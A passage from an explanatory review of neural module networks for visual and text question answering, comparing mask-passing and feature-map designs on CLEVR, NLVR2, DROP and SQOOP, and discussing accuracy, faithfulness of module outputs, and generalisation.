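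Like Johnson and colleagues' modules, an Attention module has two layers of 3×3 filters and 128 numbers per position inside. It adds a mask that restricts what enters and a final layer that reduces the 128 numbers at each position to one. The network keeps most of the opaque module's computing power, but the opacity is within each step rather than in what passes between steps.

That final number passes through a sigmoid, a function that turns any number into a value between zero and one. Many other attention models used a softmax, which makes all the weights in the image add up to one. If such a model looks for cars, a single car can get a weight of one, but two cars get half each. A mask's strength at one object therefore depends on how many others match, which makes masks harder to interpret and objects harder to count. The 2015 module network did not force its masks to add up to one either,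 so that constraint can't explain its lower accuracy.

Relate has to work across the whole image, but a 3×3 filter covers only neighbouring positions. Mascharka and colleagues therefore used dilated filters, which combine numbers from positions that are further apart. With a dilation of 4, for example, the positions are four apart. The module's five layers have dilations of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 1, so they reach 16 positions in each direction, which is enough to cross a 14×14 grid but not the 28×28 grid in a later version.

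The Same module shows how much can depend on design. It is used for questions such as "Is anything the same color as the small cube?" Mascharka and colleagues first tried a module similar to Relate, but it performed poorly, and they suspected that it couldn't keep a record of which object to match. The final version finds the brightest position in the mask, takes the 128 image features there, and multiplies each one by the corresponding feature at every other position.

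In a much simplified example, suppose three features stand for red, blue and metal. The small cube is blue and metal, (0, 2, 1). Multiplying its features number by number with those of a blue rubber ball, (0, 2, 0), gives (0, 4, 0), while a red metal ball, (2, 0, 1), gives (0, 0, 1). The "same color" module can learn to respond to the first two numbers and so mark only the blue one of the two balls. It also receives the original mask, so it can learn to leave out the cube itself. Both the poor version and the good one returned a mask, so the output format did not cause the poor version's weaker performance.

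The And and Or modules involve no learning. Mascharka and colleagues wrote them by hand, as Hu and colleagues had done. If a position has a value of 0.9 in one mask and 0.2 in the other, And returns 0.2 and Or returns 0.9.

### What a mask can carry

A mask holds far fewer numbers than a feature map, but it gives the next module everything it needs if that module also receives the image. In a scene with ten objects, a step that selects objects has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible results, one for each subset, and a mask can show any of them. The image features supply the colours, shapes and sizes.

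This works for all CLEVR functions that return objects. It fails for functions that return a colour, a number, or a yes or no, so Query and Compare return feature maps. No module turns such a map back into a mask, and therefore unreadable results occur only in the last one or two steps before the classifier.

The `compare` module in Hu and colleagues' 2017 network avoids even these feature maps, because it computes an answer directly from two masks and the image. The comparison is still unreadable, but it happens inside a single module.

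The grid sets a more practical limit. If two objects fall within the same cell, a mask can't mark one without the other. A feature map of the same size can hold more information about both, which might give opaque networks an advantage on a coarse grid.

But a mask's format doesn't guarantee that people can read it correctly. A network could in principle use small differences in brightness to pass on other information, for example by marking red objects 0.9 and blue ones 0.8.

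### Accuracy and readability in three versions

Mascharka and colleagues measured the quality of the masks as well as the accuracy of the answers. They generated 1,000 new CLEVR images with 10,000 questions and checked whether the centre of each region marked by an Attention module fell on an object that the module should have selected. Precision is the share of marked regions that were correct, and recall is the share of correct objects that the module marked.

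| Version | Accuracy | Counting | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14×14 grid | 98.7% | 96.8% | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| 14×14 grid, with mask penalty | 98.5% | 96.5% | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 28×28 grid, with mask penalty | 99.1% | 97.6% | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The first version was accurate, but its attention masks also faintly marked the background. These marks caused most of the errors in precision, which was 0.95 when only marks on objects were counted. Mascharka and colleagues suggest that training did not remove the background marks because the Query modules could ignore them. The background contains no objects, so a little attention there did not change the answers.

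To remove the marks, they added a small penalty on the total brightness of the masks. Precision more than doubled, but accuracy fell from 98.7% to 98.5%. Because they changed nothing else, this is the most direct measurement of how much accuracy the network lost by becoming more readable. The 0.2-point drop could partly be chance. Five training runs of the final version had a standard deviation of 0.07 points, and if the earlier versions varied as much, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.1.

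The larger grid then raised accuracy to 99.1% and also improved the masks. In one example, the network had to find an object in a narrow gap between two others. On the 14×14 grid, the network's mask covered the area only roughly and it answered "sphere", but on the 28×28 grid it correctly found a cylinder. Mascharka and colleagues don't report a 28×28 version without the penalty, so the penalty may still have slightly reduced the final network's accuracy.

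### Stack-NMN as a partial control

Mascharka and colleagues changed so many parts of the modules that it's hard to say which changes mattered. A second mask-passing network, described in *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2018), helps narrow this down. It revised the 2017 end-to-end network but kept most of its modules, and accuracy with expert layouts rose from 83.7% to 96.5%.

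The new network, Stack-NMN, replaces the choice of a single module with a mixture. At each step, a controller gives every module m a weight wₘ, and the weights add up to one. The network runs all the modules and averages their results:

A(t+1) = Σₘ wₘ Aₘ(t)

Here Aₘ(t) is the memory that module m would produce at step t. If `Find` has a weight of 0.98 and `Transform` has 0.02, the new memory comes almost entirely from `Find`. A small change in the weights produces a small change in the answer, so ordinary training can correct the layout. The 2017 network had to sample whole layouts and use reinforcement learning to learn from the results.

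The memory is a stack of masks, where the last mask in is the first one out. The modules pass information to each other only through these masks. To compare a cube with the object left of a sphere, the network runs `Find` for the cube and again for the sphere, which puts two masks on the stack. `Transform` replaces the sphere's mask with one for the object to its left. `Compare` then takes off both masks and produces an answer.

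The improvement of almost 13 points thus happened without any loss of readable masks between modules. Whatever had held the 2017 network at 83.7%, most of it was not the use of masks. But Hu and colleagues changed several things at once:

- The image features came from ResNet-101 instead of VGG-16.
- The layouts became soft, which changed how the network trained.
- The modules for counting and for comparing numbers gained access to image features. In 2017 they had received only masks.
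- The words that reached each module came from an LSTM that had read the whole question, so each word's vector could reflect its context.

Without expert layouts, accuracy rose from 69.0% for the 2017 network to 93.0% for Stack-NMN, a gain of 24 points, compared with 12.8 points with expert layouts. Better features and modules should help in both cases, so much of the additional gain probably came from soft layouts, which made good layouts easier to find. This reasoning is approximate, because better modules can also make them easier to find.

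On VQA, where both networks used the same image features and parse-based expert layouts, the 2017 network scored 64.9% and Stack-NMN 66.0%. The changes to modules and training therefore added only about one point. This might mean that features produced much of the gain on CLEVR, but VQA's short questions test modules and layouts much less. Training the 2017 network on CLEVR with ResNet-101 features would settle the matter, but Hu and colleagues don't report such a test.

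Soft layouts also make the network slightly less transparent than its displayed steps suggest. After training, the controller put over 98% of the weight on one module on average, or over 99.99% if it had learned from expert layouts. A person who sees only the top module at each step sees nearly the whole computation. But when Hu and colleagues forced the network to use only the top module, accuracy on the validation set fell from 96.6% to 94.8% with expert layouts, and from 93.0% to 90.0% without them. They did not retrain the network under this restriction, so a network trained with it might lose less accuracy.

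### Did the gap close?

Mascharka and colleagues say that they ["close the performance gap"] between interpretable models and the best visual reasoning methods. Their 99.1% accuracy on CLEVR supports this, but the claim is weaker if we also consider how much of the network is transparent and what information it had in training.

Query also handles counting and questions about whether something exists, so its unreadable output affects more than colours. A mask can show that the network selected the right three cylinders, but not how it turned them into the number three. Counting, which ends in this unreadable step, was the final network's weakest category, at 97.6%. A person can still count the bright patches in the mask and notice when the answer doesn't match.

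The program generator is opaque too. A reader can see whether the program fits the question, but not why the LSTMs produced it. This matters less than opacity in the modules, because a reader can spot a wrong program before the network runs it.

The remaining problem is that some networks learned from correct programs or layouts, while others learned from answers alone. The next table separates the two groups.

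| System | Correct layouts in training | Passed between steps | Image features | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mascharka and colleagues, final version | yes | masks, feature maps at the end | ResNet-101, 28×28 | 99.1% |
| Mascharka and colleagues, first version | yes | masks, feature maps at the end | ResNet-101, 14×14 | 98.7% |
| Johnson and colleagues | yes | feature maps | ResNet-101, 14×14 | 96.9% |
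| Stack-NMN | yes | masks | ResNet-101 | 96.5% |
| 2017 end-to-end network | yes | masks | VGG-16, 15×10 | 83.7% |
| MAC | no | memory vector | ResNet-101, 14×14 | 98.9% |
| FiLM | no | feature maps | ResNet-101, 14×14 | 97.7% |
| Relation Network | no | no separate steps | raw pixels | 95.5% |
| Stack-NMN | no | masks | ResNet-101 | 93.0% |
| 2017 end-to-end network | no | masks | VGG-16, 15×10 | 69.0% |

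Among the networks with correct layouts, the fairest comparison is between the first version of Mascharka and colleagues' network and Johnson and colleagues' engine. Both use the same program generator, take image features from the same source at the same resolution, and had programs for all the training questions. Mascharka's network, which passes masks between modules, made fewer than half as many errors. This is strong evidence that masks can carry the information CLEVR requires. It doesn't show that masks are better than feature maps, because Johnson's opaque modules lacked direct access to the image. With that access they might have matched the transparent network, but they could have beaten it by at most 1.3 percentage points.

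The comparison with MAC is less favourable. The final 99.1% is higher than MAC's 98.9%, but MAC used a 14×14 grid, on which the transparent network scored 98.7%, or 98.5% with clean masks. The transparent network also needed programs, and MAC did not. None of these papers reports MAC's accuracy on a 28×28 grid.

When both learned from answers alone, MAC scored 5.9 points higher than Stack-NMN. Hu and colleagues modelled Stack-NMN's controller on MAC's, but MAC can store anything in its memory, while Stack-NMN has a fixed set of modules and can store only masks. They also found that people understood Stack-NMN's steps more easily than MAC's, and they say the result fits the intuition that accuracy and explainability may conflict.

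The other scores in the table suggest a narrower conclusion. Expert layouts raised Stack-NMN by 3.5 points without any change to its masks, so more than half of its deficit came from the difficulty of learning layouts. Mascharka and colleagues' modules recovered most of the remaining 2.4-point gap to MAC on a 14×14 grid while still selecting objects with masks, which suggests that this gap came from the design of Stack-NMN's modules. Their network shows that a transparent solution exists for CLEVR, but it can't train without programs, so it's unknown whether modules like theirs could reach 98% from answers alone.

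Training may require few labelled programs. Johnson and colleagues' generator was nearly perfect after about 20,000 examples, and Mascharka and colleagues could in principle have trained their modules on its predictions. *Neural-Symbolic VQA* (2018) used far fewer, with only 270 labelled programs and 4,000 images. It converts the image into a structured description of its objects, converts the question into a program, and runs the program on the description with ordinary symbolic code. Its reasoning steps are explicit operations on a list of objects, yet it scored 99.8%, higher than any system in the table. However, someone must define every operation in advance. That is feasible for CLEVR, whose images contain only cubes, spheres and cylinders, but much harder for questions people ask about photographs.

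## Do the modules do what their names say?

Modules don't reliably do what their names say if the network learns only from final answers. In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues measured how faithful each module was by comparing its output with what a person would expect from its name. The most accurate modular network they trained on photographs was also the least faithful. Labels for the modules' outputs made them more faithful without reducing accuracy, but restricting what the modules could compute did reduce accuracy.

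### How one module takes over another's step

Suppose a network has to judge the sentence "All the dogs are black" for a picture of two dogs, only one of them black. The program counts all the dogs, counts the black dogs, and compares the two numbers:

```
equal(count(find[dogs]),
      count(filter[black](find[dogs])))
```

Subramanian and colleagues show a network that correctly judged this sentence false even though its `find[dogs]` module missed one of the dogs. They explain that `find` was also doing the work of `filter`, so it was in effect looking for black dogs. If both `find` steps had returned only the black dog and every other module had done its job, both counts would have been one and the network would have answered "true". Some other part of the network must have made up for the mistake.

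The shorter program `count(filter[black](find[dogs]))` shows why training allows this. If `find` marks only the black dogs and `filter` passes them on unchanged, the count is right for every picture. End-task supervision penalises only wrong answers, so it doesn't favour the intended behaviour, in which `find` marks all the dogs and `filter` keeps the black ones. This becomes a problem when another question needs all the dogs, or when a person looks at the output of `find` to see which dogs the network detected.

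The `find` module can only look for black dogs if information about the word "black" reaches it. Language encoders such as BERT and LXMERT make this easy because they compute each word's vector from the whole sentence. The vector for "dogs" can therefore encode "black", even if the module attends only to "dogs".

The 2018 network of Mascharka and colleagues doesn't have this leak. Its Attention modules receive no words from the question, so the "sphere" module has no information about which step comes next. This may be one reason the final version's masks were almost always correct on CLEVR, even though the network was trained without labelled masks. Training on only answers and correct programs can thus produce faithful modules, at least for images of simple shapes and with a penalty on stray marks in the masks.

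### Clear displays and predictable failures

In 2018, Hu and colleagues ran what they believed was the first test of whether people could understand module networks. They compared Stack-NMN, which passes masks between named modules, with MAC, whose repeated steps have no names.

In one test, people saw which words and image regions the network attended to at each step, along with its answer. They rated how well they understood the process on a scale from 1 (unclear) to 4 (clear). In another test, the researchers hid the answer and asked people to judge whether the network had answered correctly. Half of the answers were correct, so guessing would give a score of 0.5.

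| Network | Clarity | Failure prediction | 95% confidence interval | CLEVR accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack-NMN, expert layouts | 3.47 | 0.545 ± 0.069 | 0.476 to 0.614 | 96.5% |
| Stack-NMN, no expert layouts | 3.33 | 0.625 ± 0.067 | 0.558 to 0.692 | 93.0% |
| MAC | 2.46 | 0.565 ± 0.069 | 0.496 to 0.634 | 98.9% |

Both versions of Stack-NMN looked much clearer than MAC. This may be partly because MAC always took 12 steps, while Stack-NMN took fewer on average. But the version with the highest clarity rating had the lowest score for failure prediction. Only the version without expert layouts had a confidence interval that excludes the score expected from guessing.

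The study was too small to show that clearer displays make failures harder to predict. The widths of the intervals imply about 200 judgements per network, and the difference of 0.08 between the two versions of Stack-NMN has a margin of error of about 0.1. Still, the version with expert layouts scored a full point higher than MAC on the clarity scale, with no reliable improvement in predictions.

Hu and colleagues suspect that this version had overfitted to its expert layouts. It may have learned to display an intuitive sequence of steps while solving the problem in some other way. Without expert layouts, training rewarded a layout only for helping with the answer. If Hu and colleagues are right, expert layouts can make an explanation more plausible without making it more faithful.

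Hu and colleagues suggest a trade-off between accuracy and explainability based on their comparison of Stack-NMN with MAC. But of their own two versions of Stack-NMN, the more accurate one was also rated slightly clearer.

### Checking the output of every module

People's ratings can't show whether `find` found the right objects. For that, Subramanian and colleagues needed the correct output of each step, and they collected it for two datasets:

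- NLVR2 pairs two photographs with a sentence, and the network has to decide whether the sentence is true of them. Experts annotated the module outputs for 536 examples.
- DROP asks questions about a passage of text, often a report of a football game or an account of historical events. Many questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic. The annotations cover 215 questions.

The researchers supplied correct programs when they measured faithfulness, so that parsing errors would not count against the modules.

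In the NLVR2 network, an object detector proposes 36 boxes per image, and each module gives every box a probability. A module selects a box if it gives it a probability above 0.5. The selection is correct if the box matches one drawn by an annotator, which means that the area they share is more than half of the area they cover together. Faithfulness is the F1 score, which combines the precision and recall of the selected boxes:

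F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The researchers averaged this score over all examples. Even a perfect module could reach only 0.89, because the detector sometimes proposes no box that fits.

Modules in the DROP network spread a total probability of one over the words of the passage. If the correct output consists of N pieces of text and the module gives piece i a probability of pᵢ, its error is

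I = −Σᵢ log pᵢ

If a passage mentions two field goals, a `find[field goals]` module that gives each a probability of 0.5 has an error of 1.39. If it gives 0.9 to the longer one and 0.05 to the shorter one, the error rises to 3.10, because the error is much higher when a module gives a low probability to something it should have found. The lowest possible error varies between questions, since a correct output with many pieces has a higher error than one with few, so errors can only be meaningfully compared on the same questions.

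### Three ways to count

Every NLVR2 program contains a `count` module, because even a check that something exists asks whether the count is at least one. Subramanian and colleagues tried three designs:

- Layer-count adds up the visual features of the boxes, weighted by their probabilities, and a small neural network turns the result into a number.
- Sum-count simply adds up the probabilities. It has no learned weights and doesn't see the image.
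- Graph-count doesn't see the image either, but it has fewer than 300 learned weights, with which it discounts overlapping boxes and boxes with low probabilities.

Suppose a picture shows three dogs, and `find` gives their boxes probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. Sum-count adds these and returns 2.0 instead of 3. It has no trainable parameters, so training can correct the count only by changing the probabilities it receives. Over many pictures, the reliable way to get the counts right is for `find` to mark each dog and nothing else.

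Layer-count has access to the visual features, so it can learn to recognise how many dogs there are even if the probabilities from `find` are poor. Once the answer is right, little error is left to pass back, so `find` gets hardly any correction. In one example from the paper, `find` gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, but Layer-count still returned the correct number, three.

The next table shows how the designs affected accuracy and faithfulness. LXMERT is the black-box model from which the researchers built their modular network.

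| System | Accuracy | Faithfulness (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 71.7% | none to measure |
| Modules with Layer-count | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Modules with Sum-count | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Modules with Graph-count | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Graph-count, isolated words | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Graph-count, pretrained modules | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Graph-count, isolated words, pretrained modules | 68.7% | 0.47 |
| Highest possible faithfulness | | 0.89 |

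With Layer-count, the modular network was only half a point less accurate than LXMERT. But its faithfulness score was 0.11, which means that its intermediate results mostly don't explain its answers. So this result doesn't show that a network can be made interpretable with little loss of accuracy.

Sum-count is more faithful but makes obvious mistakes. It counts a dog twice if two boxes cover it, and twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each add up to one object that isn't there. Graph-count corrects for this and recovers 1.2 points of accuracy with the same faithfulness score. So part of the loss came from crude counting rather than from hiding the image from the counter.

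The researchers isolated the words by blanking out every word a module doesn't attend to before LXMERT encodes the sentence, which stops the leak described earlier. In one example, a module with ordinary word vectors failed to mark any llamas, presumably because it was detecting only llamas that were eating, and none were. With isolated words, it marked the llamas correctly.

They pretrained `find` and `filter` on questions from GQA, another dataset of photographs, in which people had already labelled the objects. This raised faithfulness from 0.28 to 0.36 and left accuracy at 69.6%.

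The most faithful version was 2.5 points less accurate than the one with Layer-count and 3.0 points less accurate than LXMERT. Of those 2.5 points, 1.6 came from replacing Layer-count with Graph-count and 0.9 from using isolated words. Both changes limited the information a module received or what it could compute. The extra labels used in pretraining made the modules more faithful without reducing accuracy.

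The best score, 0.47, is far below the ceiling, but not all of the shortfall comes from modules that do the wrong job. `find[dogs]` averaged 0.71, while `find` scored only 0.05 for safety pins, which are rare in the dataset. A module that detects safety pins badly gets the same low score as one that does a different job. The scores also depend on the scoring method. When the researchers stopped penalising modules for boxes that partly overlapped the right object, the best score rose to 0.62 and Layer-count's to 0.25. Layer-count remained the least faithful under every method they tried.

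The review *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (2021) interprets these results as a trade-off in which making the reasoning easier to trace requires less powerful modules or more annotations. It also describes a network that was fairly faithful even though its modules passed feature maps. Because all the maps had the same shape, researchers could apply the network's last module, which marks regions of the image, to the output of any earlier step. Most steps produced sensible regions, but one module had become a preprocessing step for the others. Modules with unreadable outputs can therefore still do their named jobs, though checking this requires an extra tool.

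### DROP, with and without a cost

On DROP, Subramanian and colleagues found two changes that made the modules more faithful, only one of which lowered accuracy. The accuracy measure is again called F1, but here it gives credit for the words an answer shares with the correct one.

| Change to the DROP network | Answer F1 | Faithfulness error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the direct-answer module | 63.5 → 60.8 | 9.5 → 6.9 |
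| Label some module outputs | 65.3 → 65.7 | 11.2 → 6.5 |
| Remove sorting and comparison modules | 65.7 → 63.8 | 6.5 → 8.4 |

The direct-answer module, `extract-answer`, picks an answer from the passage without any intermediate steps. It is useful for questions that the other modules can't express, but whenever the parser chooses it, the other modules get no training from that question, and the text encoder learns to do the reasoning internally. Removing `extract-answer` made the other modules more faithful but lowered the network's score by 2.7 points.

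The smaller network had no good way to answer questions outside the range of its modules, so this loss doesn't show that faithful modules are less accurate at their own tasks. Adding more kinds of modules might recover some of the loss, but that would take more design work, and no one can list in advance every step that questions might require.

The researchers used simple rules to guess which numbers and dates the `find-num` and `find-date` modules should return, and used these guesses as labels. The error fell by more than 40%, and answers improved slightly. The labels also helped modules that had none of their own. The error of the basic `find` module fell from 13.7 to 7.6, probably because `find-num` can only return the right number if `find` has located the right event.

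The last row of the table shows a case where accuracy and faithfulness both fell. Without a module for finding the largest number, the program for "longest touchdown" shrinks to `find[touchdown]`, so `find` also has to pick out the longest one. In one example, `find` missed a 2-yard touchdown run it should have returned. A network needs enough modules that none has to do a step its name doesn't describe.

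The three rows come from more than one experiment. The networks in the first row learned without any programs, while those in the other two had programs for 4,000 training questions.

### Whether faithful modules generalise better

If `find[dogs]` really finds all dogs, it should also work in programs that were not in the training data. Subramanian and colleagues tested this on both datasets and got opposite results.

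On NLVR2, they tested how well networks generalised from short programs to longer ones, from programs with at most one `filter` to programs with two or more, and to a combination of modules that never occurred together in training. More faithful networks did not generalise better, and the network with Layer-count, the least faithful of all, tended to generalise best.

On DROP, they trained the network on questions about maximums and "greater than", and tested it on minimums and "less than", with correct programs in both cases. It scored 32.3 F1 without labels for module outputs and 78.3 with them. This is probably because a network trained only on questions about the longest field goal can learn to return just that field goal from `find`. When a question is about the shortest, the module that computes the minimum then receives only the longest.

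On NLVR2, even the most faithful modules were often wrong, and such errors can accumulate more in longer programs. Layer-count can correct some of them because it uses the image directly. This might explain why faithfulness didn't help on this dataset, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

### Consistency instead of labels

Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models*, made modules more faithful without labelling their outputs. They used the fact that different questions share steps. "How many field goals were scored?" and "What was the shortest field goal?" both begin with `find[field goals]`, so that module should return the same result for both. If it returns the distributions p and q over the words of the passage, training adds the penalty

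KL(p ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ p)

KL is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and the penalty is zero only when p and q are identical. Gupta and colleagues found some pairs in DROP and created others with templates. For example, they paired a question about the longest field goal with a new one, "What were the field goals?" They didn't need to know the answer to the new question.

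Consistent outputs can still be wrong, but training is less likely to produce a wrong output that works for several kinds of question. For example, returning only the longest field goal works for questions about the maximum but not for counts or minimums. In an experiment on these three kinds of question, F1 on counting questions was 36.2 without the penalty, 43.0 when the researchers paired maximum and counting questions, and 58.8 when they added minimum questions. The faithfulness error fell from 110.4 to 99.2 and then to 25.9.

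| System | Answer F1 | Faithfulness error | F1 on new arithmetic programs | F1 on new filter-and-sort programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTMSN, a black box | 72.8 | none to measure | 44.1 | 59.3 |
| Module network | 70.3 | 46.3 | 29.5 | 55.6 |
| Module network with paired questions | 73.5 | 13.0 | 47.2 | 62.3 |

On ordinary test questions, the modular network scored 2.5 points below the black box without the penalty and 0.7 points above it with the penalty. The penalty also helped with unseen types of programs, but those test sets were small, and Gupta and colleagues couldn't rule out that the lead over the black box there was due to chance. The error scores aren't comparable with those from 2020.

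This is good evidence that faithfulness can increase accuracy, but only on questions the modules can handle. Gupta and colleagues left out the other DROP questions, which the 2020 network needed its direct-answer module to answer. All their training questions also came with programs.

### Labels for photographs

Later researchers returned to labelled outputs for questions about photographs. *Detection-based Intermediate Supervision for Visual Question Answering* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) gets its labels by running each program on a human-made list of the objects in the image and their relations. Earlier labels often marked only one correct object, such as the leftmost of several pillows, so training penalised the network for finding the others. With complete labels, accuracy rose from 60.83% to 61.31%. Consistency between answers to questions and their sub-questions also rose by about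 two points on each of three measures.

But the steps in this network exchange vectors, and a person who inspects it sees only a separate decoder's translation of each vector into boxes or words. The labels ensure that the decoder can read the right objects from the vector, not that the next step uses them. Some labels are also missing, because researchers can't extract a correct output for every module, according to *Multimodal Representations for Teacher-Guided Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2023).

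### Do modules specialise by themselves?

Photographs and text make it hard to know what the ideal division of labour would be. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, therefore created tasks in which they knew it. In the simplest, the network receives two numbers and a rule c, and has to compute

y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂

where each rule has its own α and β. They used between 2 and 32 rules, with one module per rule, and trained about 20,000 models in total. Some models were a single large network. Others had to learn which module to use for each rule, and in a third group the researchers assigned every rule its own module.

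The models with assigned modules were the most accurate in most comparisons, especially when there were many rules. Those that had to learn the assignment were only slightly better than the single network. They left some modules almost unused and gave others several rules, and this problem worsened as the number of rules grew. So specialised modules improved accuracy, but ordinary training didn't produce them. Two short papers on other designs reach compatible conclusions. *Interpretability in Gated Modular Neural Networks* reports that current training methods don't guarantee an interpretable division of tasks, and *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) finds that even clearly separated parts of a network may not have separate functions.

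The modules in neural module networks may specialise less well than those in Mittal and colleagues' best models, even though the program assigns each step to a module. One difference is that in the simplest of Mittal and colleagues' tasks, only one module in those models worked on each example, so no other module could do its job. In a chain such as `count(filter[black](find[dogs]))`, three modules work on the same example, so one can do part of another's job.

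Many large language models now contain another kind of module, called experts, and activate only a few of them for each piece of text. Researchers look for a description that fits each expert after training, rather than naming it in advance. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) concludes that experts perform narrow, specific operations, such as completing words. In the model examined in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), however, 65% of the experts had moderately mixed functions. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) cites growing evidence of specialisation, but also a claim that these models spread their knowledge more widely than others. Some specialisation evidently emerges without labels, but finding a description that fits an expert's existing behaviour is an easier test than checking whether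 a module does what a name chosen in advance says.

### Programs that call large models

The direct-answer problem returned when researchers began building modules from large pretrained models. *ViperGPT* claims that its intermediate values give a "fully faithful interpretation" because the program computes the answer directly from them. This is true of the program, but it can call BLIP-2, a black-box model that can answer many questions about images by itself. If the program passes most of the question to BLIP-2, the intermediate values reveal little.

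Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun (2023), in *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition*, measured how much ViperGPT's performance depended on BLIP-2, one of its modules. ViperGPT's original version used a different selection of modules for each task and outperformed BLIP-2 alone by 8.7% on average. With the same full set of modules for every task, it did 0.8% worse than BLIP-2. A version with BLIP-2 as its only module kept 95% of the full system's performance on questions with free-form answers and did better than the full system on multiple-choice questions. Without BLIP-2, the system kept 84% of its performance on free-form questions and 87% on multiple-choice questions, so the other modules could make up for much of BLIP-2's contribution.

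Newer systems let a model look at an image in steps, for example by cropping it to a smaller region. In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) checked whether those crops contained the object in the question. Among correct answers, only 57% from the system DeepEyes and 43% from Pixel-Reasoner had even one crop showing that object. The survey *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) describes the same failure in several recent systems, whose tool calls run without errors but don't provide evidence for the answer.

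Hou and colleagues blame the training reward, which depended on the final answer and on whether the model used a tool, but not on what the tool returned. Their own system, CodeV, gets a combined reward

R = λ_acc r_acc + λ_tool r_tool

where r_acc scores the answer, r_tool scores the usefulness of the crops, and the two λ's set their weights. A separate model judges each crop without seeing the reasoning that led to it. According to Hou and colleagues, this made tool use much more faithful with no loss of accuracy, which agrees with the results for labelled modules on DROP. The comparison is less controlled, though, because CodeV also differs from the other systems in its tools and training data.

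A model may produce a relevant crop without using it to answer. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) describes a test for this in language models, using tasks where a fixed rule turns an intermediate result into the answer. For example, a model might grade a student's work by scoring each item in a rubric and adding up the scores. The researchers change one of the item scores and check whether the total changes accordingly. The annotations for NLVR2 and DROP show whether a module's output is right, but they can't show how much the answer depends on it.

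## Where does modular structure raise accuracy, and where does it lower it?

Modular structure helps most when a test combines familiar things in unfamiliar ways and the network has a correct layout that keeps them separate. If the training data already covers the kinds of questions in the test, black-box models usually do about as well. More training data narrows the difference if it adds new combinations, but more examples of the same combinations have little effect. On photographs, modular systems often do worse because researchers don't know the right steps for every question, and each step can lose information that later steps need.

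In most of the experiments on unfamiliar combinations, the modules passed unreadable feature maps or vectors to each other. These experiments show how modular structure affects accuracy, but not how readable masks affect it.

### Familiar shapes in new colours

CLEVR also has a test of generalisation called CoGenT. In its training images, cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. The test images swap the two sets of colours, while spheres can have any colour in both. A network that has learned colour and shape separately should recognise a cyan cube, even though all the cyan objects in its training images were cylinders or spheres.

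Mascharka and colleagues gave this test to their transparent network and compared its results with those of the opaque network of Johnson and colleagues. Both groups then fine-tuned their networks by training them further on a small amount of new data. Mascharka and colleagues used 3,000 images and 30,000 questions with the new pairs of colour and shape.

| Network | Old pairs | New pairs | Old pairs, after fine-tuning | New pairs, after fine-tuning |
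|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues (feature maps) | 96.6% | 73.7% | 76.1% | 92.7% |
| Mascharka and colleagues (masks) | 98.8% | 75.4% | 96.9% | 96.3% |

Before fine-tuning, both networks scored about 23 points lower on the new pairs than on the old ones. The transparent network had an equally small lead on both sets of pairs. Passing masks instead of feature maps therefore made almost no difference to how well the networks generalized to new combinations.

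The type of output that modules pass to each other may have affected how well the two networks learned from new data. Fine-tuning taught both networks the new pairs, but it lowered the opaque network's accuracy on the old ones by 20 points and the transparent network's by only two. In the opaque network, a change to one module also changes the feature map that all later modules depend on, whereas in the transparent network it can only change where the mask marks the image. That might explain the result, but the two networks also differ in other ways, such as which modules receive the image features.

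### Why the cube module missed a cyan cube

The masks show what went wrong on the new pairs. In one image, the module for finding cubes marked the grey and blue cubes but missed a cyan cube, and it partly marked a brown cylinder. The module for finding brown objects had no such trouble and marked a brown cylinder as well as a brown sphere. Mascharka and colleagues measured how often the network correctly identified an object's shape and colour:

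| | Shape, old pairs | Shape, new pairs | Colour, old pairs | Colour, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Assigning each step to a module does not control which evidence the module uses. The network had a separate module for each shape and each colour, but all of these modules received the full image features. Brown objects in the training images were never cylinders, so the cube module could use brown as evidence for a cube and still get the right answers.

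The colour modules didn't use shape as a clue to colour, probably because colour is visible in any small patch of an object's surface, so shape would have helped little. Fine-tuning made the network about equally good at recognising shapes in old and new colours, but it also made the network worse at recognising shapes in the old colours. This hardly affected its answers to CLEVR questions.

### SQOOP and the wiring of modules

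*Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) tested new combinations in a simpler setting. Its dataset, SQOOP, has small images, each with five randomly placed letters and digits. Every question asks whether one character is left of, right of, above or below another, such as "Is there an A left of a B?" With 36 characters and four relations, there are 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 possible questions.

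Each image contains both characters from the question, along with decoys. If the question is whether an A is left of a B, the A is left of some other character, and some other character is left of the B. A network therefore can't answer by checking only half of the question.

The researchers varied how many partners each character had in the training questions. In the hardest version, each first character had only one partner, so a network might be trained on A with B but never on A with C. This version had 144 different training questions, and the test used the other 4,896. Every version had a million training examples, so the versions differed only in the variety of those examples.

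The module networks had three modules for each question, one for each character and one for the relation. Bahdanau and colleagues connected the same modules in two ways:

```
tree:   left_of( A(image), B(image) )
chain:  left_of( B( A(image) ) )
```

In the tree, the modules for A and B both receive the image, and the third module combines their results. In the chain, only the A module receives the image, so it must pass on everything the later modules need.

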